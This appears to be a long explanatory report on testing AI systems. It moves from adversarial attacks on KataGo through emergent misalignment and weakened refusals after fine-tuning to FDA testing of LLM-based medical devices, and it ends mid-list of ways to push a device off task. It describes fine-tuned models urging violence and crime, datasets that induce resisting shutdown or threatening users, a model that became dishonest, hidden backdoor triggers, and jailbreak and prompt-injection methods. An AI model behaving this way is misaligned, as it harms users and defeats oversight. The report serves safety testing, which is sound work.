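For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers but still lost to the latest one. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore gave partial protection, but it made KataGo weaker in ordinary games, 66% of which the undefended 2022 version won against the defended program.

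The third defence tested Wu's suggestion that KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, had learned a local way to judge whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. The researchers trained a program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It won two of three games against professionals, but an adapted ring attack beat it 78% of the time. Training the attacker took more than four times as much computing power in total as training the transformer program, so the result is weak evidence about how much computing power an attack needs, but it does show that convolution was not the only cause of the weakness.

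The first two defences trained KataGo to counter the attacks in its training games, but it failed again when the ring's size, its place on the board or the stones inside it changed. A human would see the same threat each time. The transformer program had a new network but still learned by playing itself, which Tseng and colleagues consider a likely remaining cause of the weakness. An opponent with the same weakness rarely builds a ring, so the training games contain few examples of one.

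One suggested defence is to train against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of such methods in another two-player setting. Programs trained this way were generally harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent, but a dedicated attacker eventually beat every program more than half the time. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks used 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so finding them with less might also help defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations a program handles badly and does not train an attacker first.

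### Why the average sets no limit

If a fatal ring appeared in one of every 100 million ordinary games, and KataGo lost all of those games, no rating could detect the effect. KataGo had trained on about 57 million games against itself, so it would most likely have seen no such game. A tester sampling ordinary games at random would need about 300 million of them for a 95% chance of finding one. Wang and colleagues' attacker needed only about a million games, because it could build on what had worked before, and it could then produce the ring in almost every game.

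Game theorists measure the worst case by a strategy's exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent wins against it than against perfect play. An attack can only show that exploitability is at least a certain amount. Even if the attack fails, a better attacker may exist. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the programs they had trained to beat, but the attacker from round nine beat all three programs.

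### Who has an opponent

Most of the systems in the earlier sections don't face an opponent who looks for their weaknesses. A tumour's shape doesn't depend on what Transpara misses, and a cyclone's strength doesn't depend on whether an AI model underestimates strong cyclones. For these systems, the most useful evidence is average performance over relevant patients or weather, together with separate tests on rare cases. Even KataGo's rating remains a reasonable guide for players who use the program to review their own games. KataGo had been public for about three years before anyone reported the ring attack.

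Malware scanners, content filters and fraud detectors do face opponents, but some of those opponents can test their attacks more freely than others. A criminal who buys a malware scanner can run it privately and alter a file until it passes, which is close to what Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. A spammer can post many versions of a message and see which ones stay up. A thief with stolen cards gets fewer tries against a bank's fraud detector, because each refused payment may block a card and alert the bank. Regular updates also help the bank because they change the detector, whereas the attacks on KataGo were trained on a fixed target.

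Keeping a model secret gives only limited protection. Without further training, the ring attacker won 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Even a 3.5% success rate would be valuable to an attacker who can try many times, such as a spammer. If each attempt had an independent 3.5% chance, 100 attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success.

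A system with no opponents can also gain them when money is at stake. If a clinic earned a fee for every referral, its staff would have a reason to retake eye photographs until the software flagged one. Users can also push a chat-based medical device outside its purpose without meaning any harm, because they can type whatever they like.

### What could bound the worst case

In small games, a computer can find a program's worst case exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the best possible opponent for each program, because tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) uses Connect Four and Chomp, for which computers can calculate the perfect moves, and finds that high-scoring programs still miss some of the exact sequences that perfect play requires. Go has about 10^172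 possible positions, far too many for either approach.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 problems in which a solver proved whether a group of stones could survive. The solver identifies a zone outside which no move affects the answer, then checks the relevant replies inside it. The proof holds whatever the opponent does, but it doesn't guarantee that KataGo will find the right moves.

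Formal verification proves that a network has a property for every input in a stated region. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did this for networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that within set ranges of distance, angle and speed, the networks would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Each network had only five inputs and 300 artificial neurons, and engineers could write down what counted as a wrong answer.

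For image classifiers, researchers can sometimes certify that no change to a picture below a chosen size will alter the output. The certificate does not show that the original output was right, and it does not cover larger changes, such as those from a new camera. *Position* (2025), whose full title states that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes how defences against particular attacks have repeatedly led to new attacks. A certificate ends that cycle for the changes it covers, but attackers can still use other changes.

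Even choosing which positions a guarantee should cover is difficult in Go. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which turned a ring into an ordinary group. Because one stone can change the correct assessment, a network guaranteed to give the same output for all nearby positions would sometimes be wrong.

Where no proof is available, the seller of a malware scanner could at least pay attackers to try to defeat it, and report what access they had, how much they spent and how often they succeeded. A buyer could then judge how well the scanner resists attackers with similar resources, though not better-funded ones. The operator of a system can also limit the damage from its mistakes. If a bank phones the customer before releasing any transfer above £5,000, a thief who gets past the fraud model still has to fool the customer or keep each transfer to £5,000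 or less.

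## Language models fine-tuned for one task

KataGo can only choose where to place a stone, and IDx-DR can only return one of three results. But a language model that an insurer has fine-tuned to draft replies to claims will still answer questions about chest pain or how to rob a bank, because it started as a general model and kept most of its other abilities. Its purpose is narrow, but the range of things it will respond to stays broad unless its makers add software that blocks everything else.

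Fine-tuning can also change those other answers, because a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. At each step, the training software measures the loss L on some examples of the task and adjusts the parameters θ in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

new θ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L records how strongly the loss responds to each parameter, and η sets the size of the step. If S is a score for some other behaviour, such as how often the model refuses to help a burglar, the same step changes it by approximately:

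change in S ≈ −η ∇S(θ) · ∇L(θ)

To first order, a small fine-tuning step on one task leaves a model's performance on another unchanged only if the gradients for the two tasks are at right angles, and nothing in ordinary fine-tuning makes them so. The fine-tuning method LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of extra ones, but the model uses the extra parameters for every answer too. Researchers have to test whether the side effects are large enough to matter.

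### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and called for the eradication of humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Betley's team named the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

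The training also worked as intended. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time, according to *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, Nature Asia's press summary of the article. A test limited to programming would have shown that the model had learned its task.

To measure the wider effect, the researchers asked open questions and had another copy of GPT-4o rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Coherent answers that scored below 30 for alignment counted as misaligned. The most important control used the same vulnerable code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. The effect was mostly absent in models fine-tuned on this version, which suggests that the vulnerable code alone was not enough to cause it.

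Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates and repeats the comparison on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

| Model | Training data | Questions | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None added | Selected set | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 8 selected questions | 20% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 48 questions fixed in advance | 6% |
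| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Insecure code | The same 8 | 1.8% to 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Insecure code for a security course | The same 8 | 4.5% to 8.0% |

The best-known figure, 20%, comes from eight questions that the researchers selected. The 6% figure is a better guide to how often the model misbehaved, though it also depends on the choice of questions. On the smaller model, the effect was weak and the security course did not help. The control is therefore good evidence about GPT-4o but not about language models in general.

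### Bad advice about health and cars

Training a model on bad advice has a stronger effect than training it on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the wrong answers in any one subject, but not after training on the correct ones. When a user asked a version trained on wrong car advice for ways to make money quickly, it first listed robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

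The subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than the obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to spot in a dataset. Rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers instead of showing it examples produced the same effect.

Other groups have confirmed the effect of bad advice, though not every time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27% of unrelated prompts after training on bad medical advice, 35% after risky financial advice and 27% after dangerous sports advice. But *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found almost no misalignment in two open models trained on OpenAI's wrong answers. One of them, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, reached 27.7% in Nadaf's experiments with a different dataset. Su and colleagues counted answers as misaligned only if they showed clear intent to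 harm people or promoted illegal or unethical acts, which would lower their figure.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. A company's fine-tuned model won't necessarily have this problem, but the company can't rule it out from the model's size.

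### A persona already in the model, or spillover

Researchers disagree about why such narrow training changes a model's behaviour on other subjects. On one account, a general model has learned from its training text to imitate many kinds of writer, including malicious ones. If it then trains on thousands of competent but harmful answers, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to write as a malicious person would, and that person would also behave badly elsewhere. Flawed code written for a security course has less of this effect because a well-meaning teacher could also have written it.

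The rival account explains the broad effect as spillover, without such a character. Training changes whatever parameters reduce the loss on the task, and some of those parameters also affect other behaviour, as in the formula above. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) likewise argues for explaining the effect through ordinary generalisation from the training data instead of comparing models to people.

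Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of personas in GPT-4o's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. They used a sparse autoencoder to separate these activations into about two million features, each of which responds to particular kinds of text. Training the model on wrong answers made some features more active, including one that normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o made its answers misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the effect.

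They found the feature by examining models that were already misaligned, so it could have been a symptom of the misalignment. Nadaf therefore defined the persona before any harmful training. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same response twice, after an instruction that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or careful, so any difference in the activations came from the description. He kept the few directions in which the activations differed most, and found that the directions from four unrelated subjects overlapped heavily.

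He then removed those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning by replacing each activation vector h with h − UUᵀh, where the columns of the matrix U are the directions, made orthonormal. In a second experiment, he added the directions to the original model's activations as it answered, without any fine-tuning.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning only | 27.7% |
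| Persona directions removed during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| The same number of random directions removed | 27.5% |
| Persona directions added to the untouched model, at increasing strength | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |
| A random direction added to the untouched model | No misalignment |

These results favour the persona account, but less strongly than the fall to zero suggests. When Nadaf removed the directions during training, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score on the narrow task fell from 90% to 0%. The removal may therefore have prevented broader misalignment only by preventing the model from learning the narrow task. Adding a direction associated with reckless speakers produces reckless answers, as one would expect. This shows that the direction exists before fine-tuning, but not that fine-tuning works through it. When Nadaf removed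 the directions from a model that was already misaligned, the misalignment fell by only about a third.

The experiments also produced some evidence of spillover. Nadaf measured how the first step of training changed the model's preference for misaligned answers. Insecure code increased it more than the same code for a security course, but the difference was only about 7% of the increase they shared. A step on harmless chat pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers than a step on insecure code did. Most of the early drift therefore came from fine-tuning of any kind, and a small part depended on the apparent intent.

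*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This fits the idea that the original model partly determines the outcome, though both the persona account and the spillover account could explain it. Most plausibly, both mechanisms operate. If so, the persona account explains why harmful data has such dramatic effects, and spillover is a reason to test models trained on harmless data too.

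### What if the training data are good?

Companies that sell specialised models don't train them to give bad advice, and experiments give buyers little reason to fear that a model trained on accurate data, such as verified tax advice, will give harmful advice on other subjects. GPT-4o did not become misaligned when Wang and colleagues trained it on correct answers in the same subjects. In one of Nadaf's comparisons, training on a mixture of harmful data from four subjects led to misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a harmless mixture of the same size.

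How accurate the data must be depends on the subject. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, but only at 75% for code. A health dataset checked by doctors should have far fewer wrong answers than 25%, but one copied from an internet forum might not. Training on fewer than 150 examples of secure code almost entirely removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

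But accurate or harmless data can have other side effects. In a later study, Betley's group fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names, and it began to respond as if it were living in the 19th century. The result is easy to explain afterwards, because people used those names then, but few developers would have thought to test for it.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, looked for many more such cases. They chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and acting distressed, and used software to search for datasets that would induce them while looking like ordinary training data. The search produced 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers, that raised the chosen behaviour above its usual rate in a small model. One contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model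 trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies. Of the 6,575 datasets, 72% had the intended effect on all five other models tested.

The researchers then asked 21 machine learning specialists to read some of the datasets and pick a behaviour each one would induce. The specialists were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets induced several behaviours. A leading language model was right 86% of the time, though many of its correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets induced. Reading the training data is therefore a poor way to rule out side effects.

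The study does not show how likely this is to happen by accident, because the software searched for datasets with side effects. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained the model again. Ye and colleagues also describe an unplanned case, in which Anthropic discovered after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that training data meant to teach it business skills had made it more dishonest. The company left that part of the training out of the next version. Opus 4.7 is a general model, but a firm that wanted a specialised sales assistant might well choose similar data.

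Behaviour outside the validated task can also come from the model a company starts with. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about invented characters, such as Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The documents alone did not lead the models to discourage friendships. The researchers then fine-tuned the models only to explain science in the rubber-duck style, and the models began urging users to let their friendships drift away. Across three characters and two models, each character's second behaviour, which was not in the fine-tuning data, rose from 0% to between 23% and 93%. The same fine-tuning had no such effect on models that had not seen the documents.

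The pairing was artificial, and a developer is unlikely to encounter one as strong. But it shows that two companies could fine-tune different models on the same harmless dataset and get a side effect in only one of them, even if both models had passed the same tests beforehand.

### Weaker refusals after harmless training

A more common side effect of harmless fine-tuning is that the model refuses fewer harmful requests, as Qi and colleagues pointed out in 2023. Unlike emergent misalignment, this doesn't necessarily lead the model to produce harmful content that the user didn't ask for.

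In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how benign training affected refusals in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models. Three of the five training datasets contained varied instructions and answers, one of them about programming. The other two were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They gave each version 288 harmful requests and counted how many it complied with.

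Compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 81 of the 90 versions trained on instructions, but in only 3 of the 48 trained on mathematics or medical questions. All three were copies of OLMo-2-13B trained on mathematics. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 ordinary instructions, its answer began with "Plan the heist", while a copy trained on mathematics still refused. When the researchers trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA, the effect was larger, and Llama's compliance rose from less than 1% to between 54% and 84%.

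In the study by Cao and colleagues, the two narrowest datasets did the least harm, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in the same Llama model after LoRA training on the same mathematics problems. Differences in the training settings or the harmful requests used for testing might explain the disagreement. Even within the first study, copies that differed only in the random numbers used in training had compliance rates up to 26 points apart. This is the same underspecification as in the image classifiers, so a developer has to test the copy it plans to release.

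Cao and colleagues also tested whether the models had lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted a simple classifier to each original model's activations and applied it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the classifier separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions, with an AUC of at least 0.998. But just before the answer began, the activations for harmful requests had become more like those for harmless ones. At that point, in the versions with weakened refusals, the classifier missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at its original threshold.

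So the information was still in the model, but it led to a refusal less reliably. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also attributes the problem to the step that turns recognition into refusal. A classifier used to monitor a fine-tuned model should therefore read the activations at the end of the request, not at the start of the answer.

### Can developers limit the side effects?

Stopping training early might reduce emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models usually mastered the task before becoming misaligned, and that stopping at that point avoided the misalignment in most cases while keeping more than 90% of the task performance. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), however, found that unsafe behaviour on other subjects rose predictably with what the model learned about the subject it was trained on, and that changing the usual training settings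 generally could not reduce one without the other. Training only the last few layers of the network sometimes could.

Early stopping looks less promising for refusals. In the runs that Cao and colleagues followed, compliance had already risen by 9 points after an eighth of the training, and it eventually rose by 22. A developer who stops early still needs to check both kinds of behaviour.

### A test plan for an insurer

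Suppose an insurer fine-tunes an open model on 5,000 past letters so that customers can ask it about their claims. Experts then review the model's replies to 500 held-out letters and judge 94% of them correct. This is a proper validation study of the task, but it covers only the first row of this table.

| Test | Example | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Task benchmark | Is storm damage to a fence covered? | Wrong replies about claims |
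| General knowledge and reasoning | School and university exam questions | Lost abilities |
| Harmful requests | How do I fake a burglary? | Weaker refusals |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | How do burglars get past this lock? | Needless refusals |
| Open questions on other subjects | I feel bored. What should I do? | Broad misalignment |
| Sets for particular behaviours | A customer insists on a false reading of the policy | Flattery, deception or discrimination |
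| Unrelated questions in the format of the training letters | A claim form that asks for medical advice | Faults that appear only in a familiar setting |

General knowledge tests are a poor substitute for the checks in the rows below them. When Su and colleagues trained models on answers written in the style of an evil character, the models became clearly more malicious, but their scores on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge in many subjects, barely changed. The last row is included because Su and colleagues also trained models to misbehave only when a request began with a certain word. Without that word, the models seemed nearly normal. The insurer is unlikely to deliberately train in such a trigger, but a data supplier could, and the layout of the letters might accidentally act as one.

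The insurer should test the model on every prompt both before and after fine-tuning. In the study by Cao and colleagues, Ministral-8B complied with 24% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. If the insurer tested such a model only after fine-tuning, it might blame its own training for a fault that was already there. With a safer model, it might miss a rise in compliance from 1% to 5% because 5% looked acceptable.

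Domingues and colleagues built the EMERGE benchmark for this kind of comparison. Its 3,202 prompts cover eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous advice. It excludes prompts on the subject of the fine-tuning, because a model trained on bad medical advice does not show a broader problem by giving more bad medical advice. Two AI graders score the answers, and the benchmark records refusals, coherence and general ability separately. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment differed widely in which behaviours had changed. For the insurer, a rise in deception would matter more than a rise in rude jokes, and a single score could hide the difference.

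Suppose the insurer tests both versions on 400 prompts about deception. Both give a deceptive answer to 2 of them, only the original does so on 2 others, and only the fine-tuned version does so on another 10. The rate of deceptive answers has risen from 1% to 3%. If fine-tuning had made no difference, either version would be equally likely to be the deceptive one on each of the 12 prompts where they differ, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen about 4% of the time.

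That is weak evidence if the insurer tests eight behaviours, because the chance of at least one result falling below 5% by luck alone is about one in three. The insurer could sensibly write several hundred new prompts about deception and run both versions on them. Collecting ten answers to each old prompt would help less, because those answers would not be independent cases.

If the rise is real, the insurer will want to know what caused it. EMERGE uses a second model for this, fine-tuned on the same questions but with well-behaved answers. Similarly, the insurer could have the original model rewrite the 5,000 letters, then train a copy of that model on the rewrites. If deception rises only with the human letters, something the staff wrote is probably responsible. If it rises with both sets, the format or the training settings are more likely causes. The insurer can decide against releasing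 the model without this experiment, but would need it to fix the model.

### What activations can add

The prompts in the plan test only for things the insurer thought of, but comparing the activations of the two versions might reveal other changes. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose when the share of wrong answers was larger, so the feature was an early warning in that experiment.

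*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need a known bad feature. The researchers ran a model before and after fine-tuning on random web text and averaged the differences in activations over the first few words. When they added this average to the model's activations as it wrote, the text resembled the fine-tuning data. An AI investigator with access to these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models.

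The insurer already knows what it trained on, so a trace that points to insurance letters would add nothing. A trace that pointed to flattery or aggression would be worth following up with new prompts. Finding no trace is less informative, because the researchers could mostly remove the trace by mixing ordinary web text into the training data. Wang and colleagues also had an easier task than the insurer would, since they knew which misbehaviour to look for.

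A customer who fine-tunes a model through a provider's online service usually sees only the model's answers, so it can't compare activations. The provider has the parameters of both the original and the fine-tuned model, so it could compare activations for each customer and test the model on a standard set of harmful requests before handing it over. The customer would still have to write the prompts specific to its business, such as ones that test whether the model tells people they are covered when they are not.

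## Medical devices built on language models

A company worried about what its language model might tell people can have the model handle the conversation and leave the decisions to ordinary software. UpDoc, a Californian start-up, designed its diabetes app this way. Patients report their blood sugar by voice or text, and the app tells them how much insulin to take. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 (K253281). The company announced the clearance six months later and described the app as the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026).

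The design makes the dose predictable, but patients can still say anything to the app, and the model has to respond. In August 2026 the FDA published ideas for testing these responses, including answers to questions outside a device's task.

### One conversation about insulin

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a prescription-only product for adults with type 2 diabetes. It consists of a website for clinicians, a phone app for patients, and a cloud application with a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service. A clinician first enters a treatment plan, which specifies the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood glucose, and the rule for adjusting the dose. The plan also covers what the patient should do about high or low readings and symptoms.

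Suppose the plan starts at 20 units each evening and aims for morning readings of 80 to 130 milligrams per decilitre. If the last three readings average more than 130, the dose goes up by 10%. The patient's previous two readings were 140 and 145. This morning the patient tells the app that the meter read 150, that last night's dose was 20 units and that nothing feels wrong.

The conversational part has to turn this into data: a reading of 150, a dose of 20 units and no symptoms. Fixed rules then calculate an average of 145 and a new dose of 22 units, which the app passes on to the patient. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes the dosing logic as a locked, deterministic algorithm, so the same data always produce the same dose.

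The company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, lists further safeguards. Unless the clinician sets a different limit, an adjustment can't change the dose by more than 20%. Increases must be at least three days apart. The dose can fall every day, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan mentions, the app may change the dose, or lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. It always locks for a symptom that the plan doesn't mention.

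### What the FDA reviewed

UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator from Hygieia in which patients enter their readings on a keypad. UpDoc's submission included software and cybersecurity tests, along with human-factors studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. UpDoc's summary states that "No clinical testing was performed", and the FDA's summary lists clinical studies as "Not applicable".

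This is reasonable for the dosing rules, which resemble d-Nav's and which engineers can check line by line, but less reassuring for the conversation, which d-Nav doesn't have. Neither document mentions a language model. They describe "voice and chat interfaces" for entering data, but don't report how often the software recorded a spoken value correctly or how it replied when patients changed the subject. The company may have tested both, since the FDA refers to thorough software testing "across anticipated use scenarios", but a hospital can't learn the results from the public record.

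Supporters of the app often cite an earlier randomised trial from Stanford, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023. Sharif Vakili, now UpDoc's chief executive, co-wrote the paper. For eight weeks, 32 adults with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin either with a voice assistant on a smart speaker or with usual care. The median time to reach the best dose was 15 days with the assistant and more than 56 days without it.

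The trial is encouraging evidence that people will follow a dosing plan by voice. But it began in 2021 with earlier software, so it provides little evidence of how reliably today's language model understands patients. It was also far too small to rule out rare errors. Even if none of the 16 people given the assistant had received a dangerous instruction, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of patients who would receive one would be about 17%.

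Officials and lawyers disagree about whether UpDoc counts as a generative AI device. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, told MedTech Dive after the announcement that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that was enabled by generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) treats K253281 as proof that a narrow language-model function under a clinician's supervision can get 510(k) clearance.

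The two positions might be compatible. The FDA regulates what a device does medically, and the function it compared with d-Nav was a dose calculation that involves no generated text. If the department classifies UpDoc by that function, it could leave the app out of its count even though the product contains a language model. In that case, the clearance is a weak precedent for a device whose model gives the medical advice itself.

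### What fixed rules contain

UpDoc's limits on the dose hold whatever the patient says. A patient who begs for 60 units, or tries to trick the model into recommending them, can't make the dosing rules exceed the clinician's limits. This resembles the proofs for the aircraft collision networks, which covered every input in a stated range. No amount of testing on sample conversations could give the same assurance about a model that chose the dose itself.

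But the rules work on the data the model records. Suppose a patient's last three readings are 120, 125 and 115, an average of 120, so the dose should stay at 20 units. If the model records the spoken 115 as 150, the average becomes 132 and the dose rises to 22. The limit on changes keeps this error small. The limit doesn't help if the model records a dangerously low reading of 58 as 158. The patient needs to eat something sweet at once, but nothing in the recorded data would prompt the app to advise it.

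The 20% limit also applies to each adjustment separately. If the model kept mishearing the same patient, perhaps because of an accent, four increases of 20% would double the dose. At the shortest permitted interval, that could happen within ten days, unless the dose reached the clinician's maximum first. UpDoc supports a Bluetooth glucose meter, which avoids this problem, but the meter can't report symptoms. A patient might mention feeling "a bit wobbly" in the night and blame a bad mattress, and if the model records no symptoms, the lock won't engage.

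The dose also has to reach the patient unchanged. If the language model writes the sentence that contains the number, it could in principle write 32 instead of 22. Inserting the number into a fixed sentence would be safer, but the public documents don't specify which method UpDoc uses. The app keeps a separate record of the patient's current instructions, so a careful patient could notice a mismatch.

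Questions about anything other than insulin are harder to contain because the dosing rules don't cover them. A patient may ask whether to stop another diabetes drug before a scan, or whether a rash matters. The app should lock if the model treats the rash as a symptom. If the model treats it as small talk, the reply depends on the model's training, its instructions and any filters around it.

The FDA also approved in advance a list of changes that UpDoc can make without a new application, such as adding Spanish or Mandarin. The list doesn't include replacing the language model. Every change has to preserve the deterministic dosing, which protects the calculation, but the model could still misinterpret patients in new ways when it works in a new language.

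The design removes the most frightening possibility, an invented dose, but leaves two questions open. UpDoc could answer them by publishing how often the app records readings and symptoms correctly, with separate results for different accents, and how it responds to a few thousand questions about other subjects.

### The FDA's discussion paper

UpDoc's approach suits tasks that a clinician can write down as rules, but many companies want the model itself to interpret symptoms or recommend treatment. On 18 August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper about such devices and invited comments until 19 October.

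*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance. On its web page for the paper, the FDA adds that the paper proposes no change of policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. A company can't rely on the paper as a standard, and the FDA hasn't committed to accepting the evidence it describes. The department's spokesperson said the agency will use the responses to develop future guidance.

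The agency starts with a grid for judging risk. One axis is how independently the software acts. At the lowest level, it provides information that doesn't direct the user to do anything, such as a heart-risk score. At the next level, it provides information that directs an action. Above that, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest level it acts fully autonomously. The other axis is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

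In the FDA's examples, recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk, although both only provide information. The FDA also ranks autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat as less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't make it less directive.

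Advice on adjusting long-acting insulin is another of the high-risk examples, which makes UpDoc hard to classify. Its maker could argue that the generative part only collects data, a low-risk function. A reviewer could reply that a wrong reading leads directly to a wrong dose. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but says they give companies and reviewers no consistent basis for placing a device. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, and warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of the risk.

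### Ten kinds of test

No one can test everything a patient might type. The FDA compares the problem with training doctors, who qualify without having seen every case they might meet. It therefore suggests a "competency-based" approach, which combines standard tests, a trial in realistic conditions and continued checks once the device is in use.

The tests would apply to the finished product as patients will use it, and a good score for the foundation model alone would not be enough. A device maker adds instructions, filters, medical sources and sometimes fine-tuning, which can change answers on subjects far from the training data, so two devices built on the same model may behave very differently.

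Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, lists the ten elements of the proposed tests in a table and explains them with examples for an imagined insulin app.

| Element | What testers would check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Whether the device sends people to get help in time, but not needlessly | A patient mentions chest pain while reporting breakfast |
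| Keeping within scope | Whether users can draw it into other tasks | A patient asks for a weight-loss drug |
| Handling uncertainty | Whether it admits doubt and defers to a clinician | Guidelines disagree about a frail patient's target |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups | A new steroid prescription raises blood sugar |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions before a conclusion | A high reading follows a missed dose |
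| Handling measurements | Dose calculations, unit conversions, implausible values | A reading of 7, normal in the units used in Europe |
| Communication | Clear, humane language that doesn't invite blind trust | A patient doesn't know what "fasting" means |
| Robustness | Stable answers when testers repeat or reword a question | A patient gives the symptoms before the reading |
| Performance in subgroups | Accents, dialects, literacy and demographic groups | A patient has a strong regional accent |
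| Acting as an agent | Noticing failed tools, asking a human before irreversible steps | The glucose meter stops sending data |

A company would choose the elements that fit its device's purpose and risk. It would have to set its methods and pass marks in advance and use graders independent of both the company and the model's developer. A grader could be another language model, if it is also independent of both. The AI graders that Feng and colleagues tried disagreed with physicians, so a company that uses one should have clinicians mark a sample of the same answers.

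### Keeping a device within its task

The IDx-DR trial did not measure accuracy on glaucoma, and the FDA handled that gap with a warning on the label. The scope element would make behaviour outside the task part of the test itself. Testers would try four ways of getting a device to leave its task:

- adversarial prompts, in which a user deliberately tries to defeat the restrictions, for example by asking the insulin app to play a doctor in a film;
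- prompt injection, in which the model treats text from another source as a command, such as an instruction hidden in an imported food diary;
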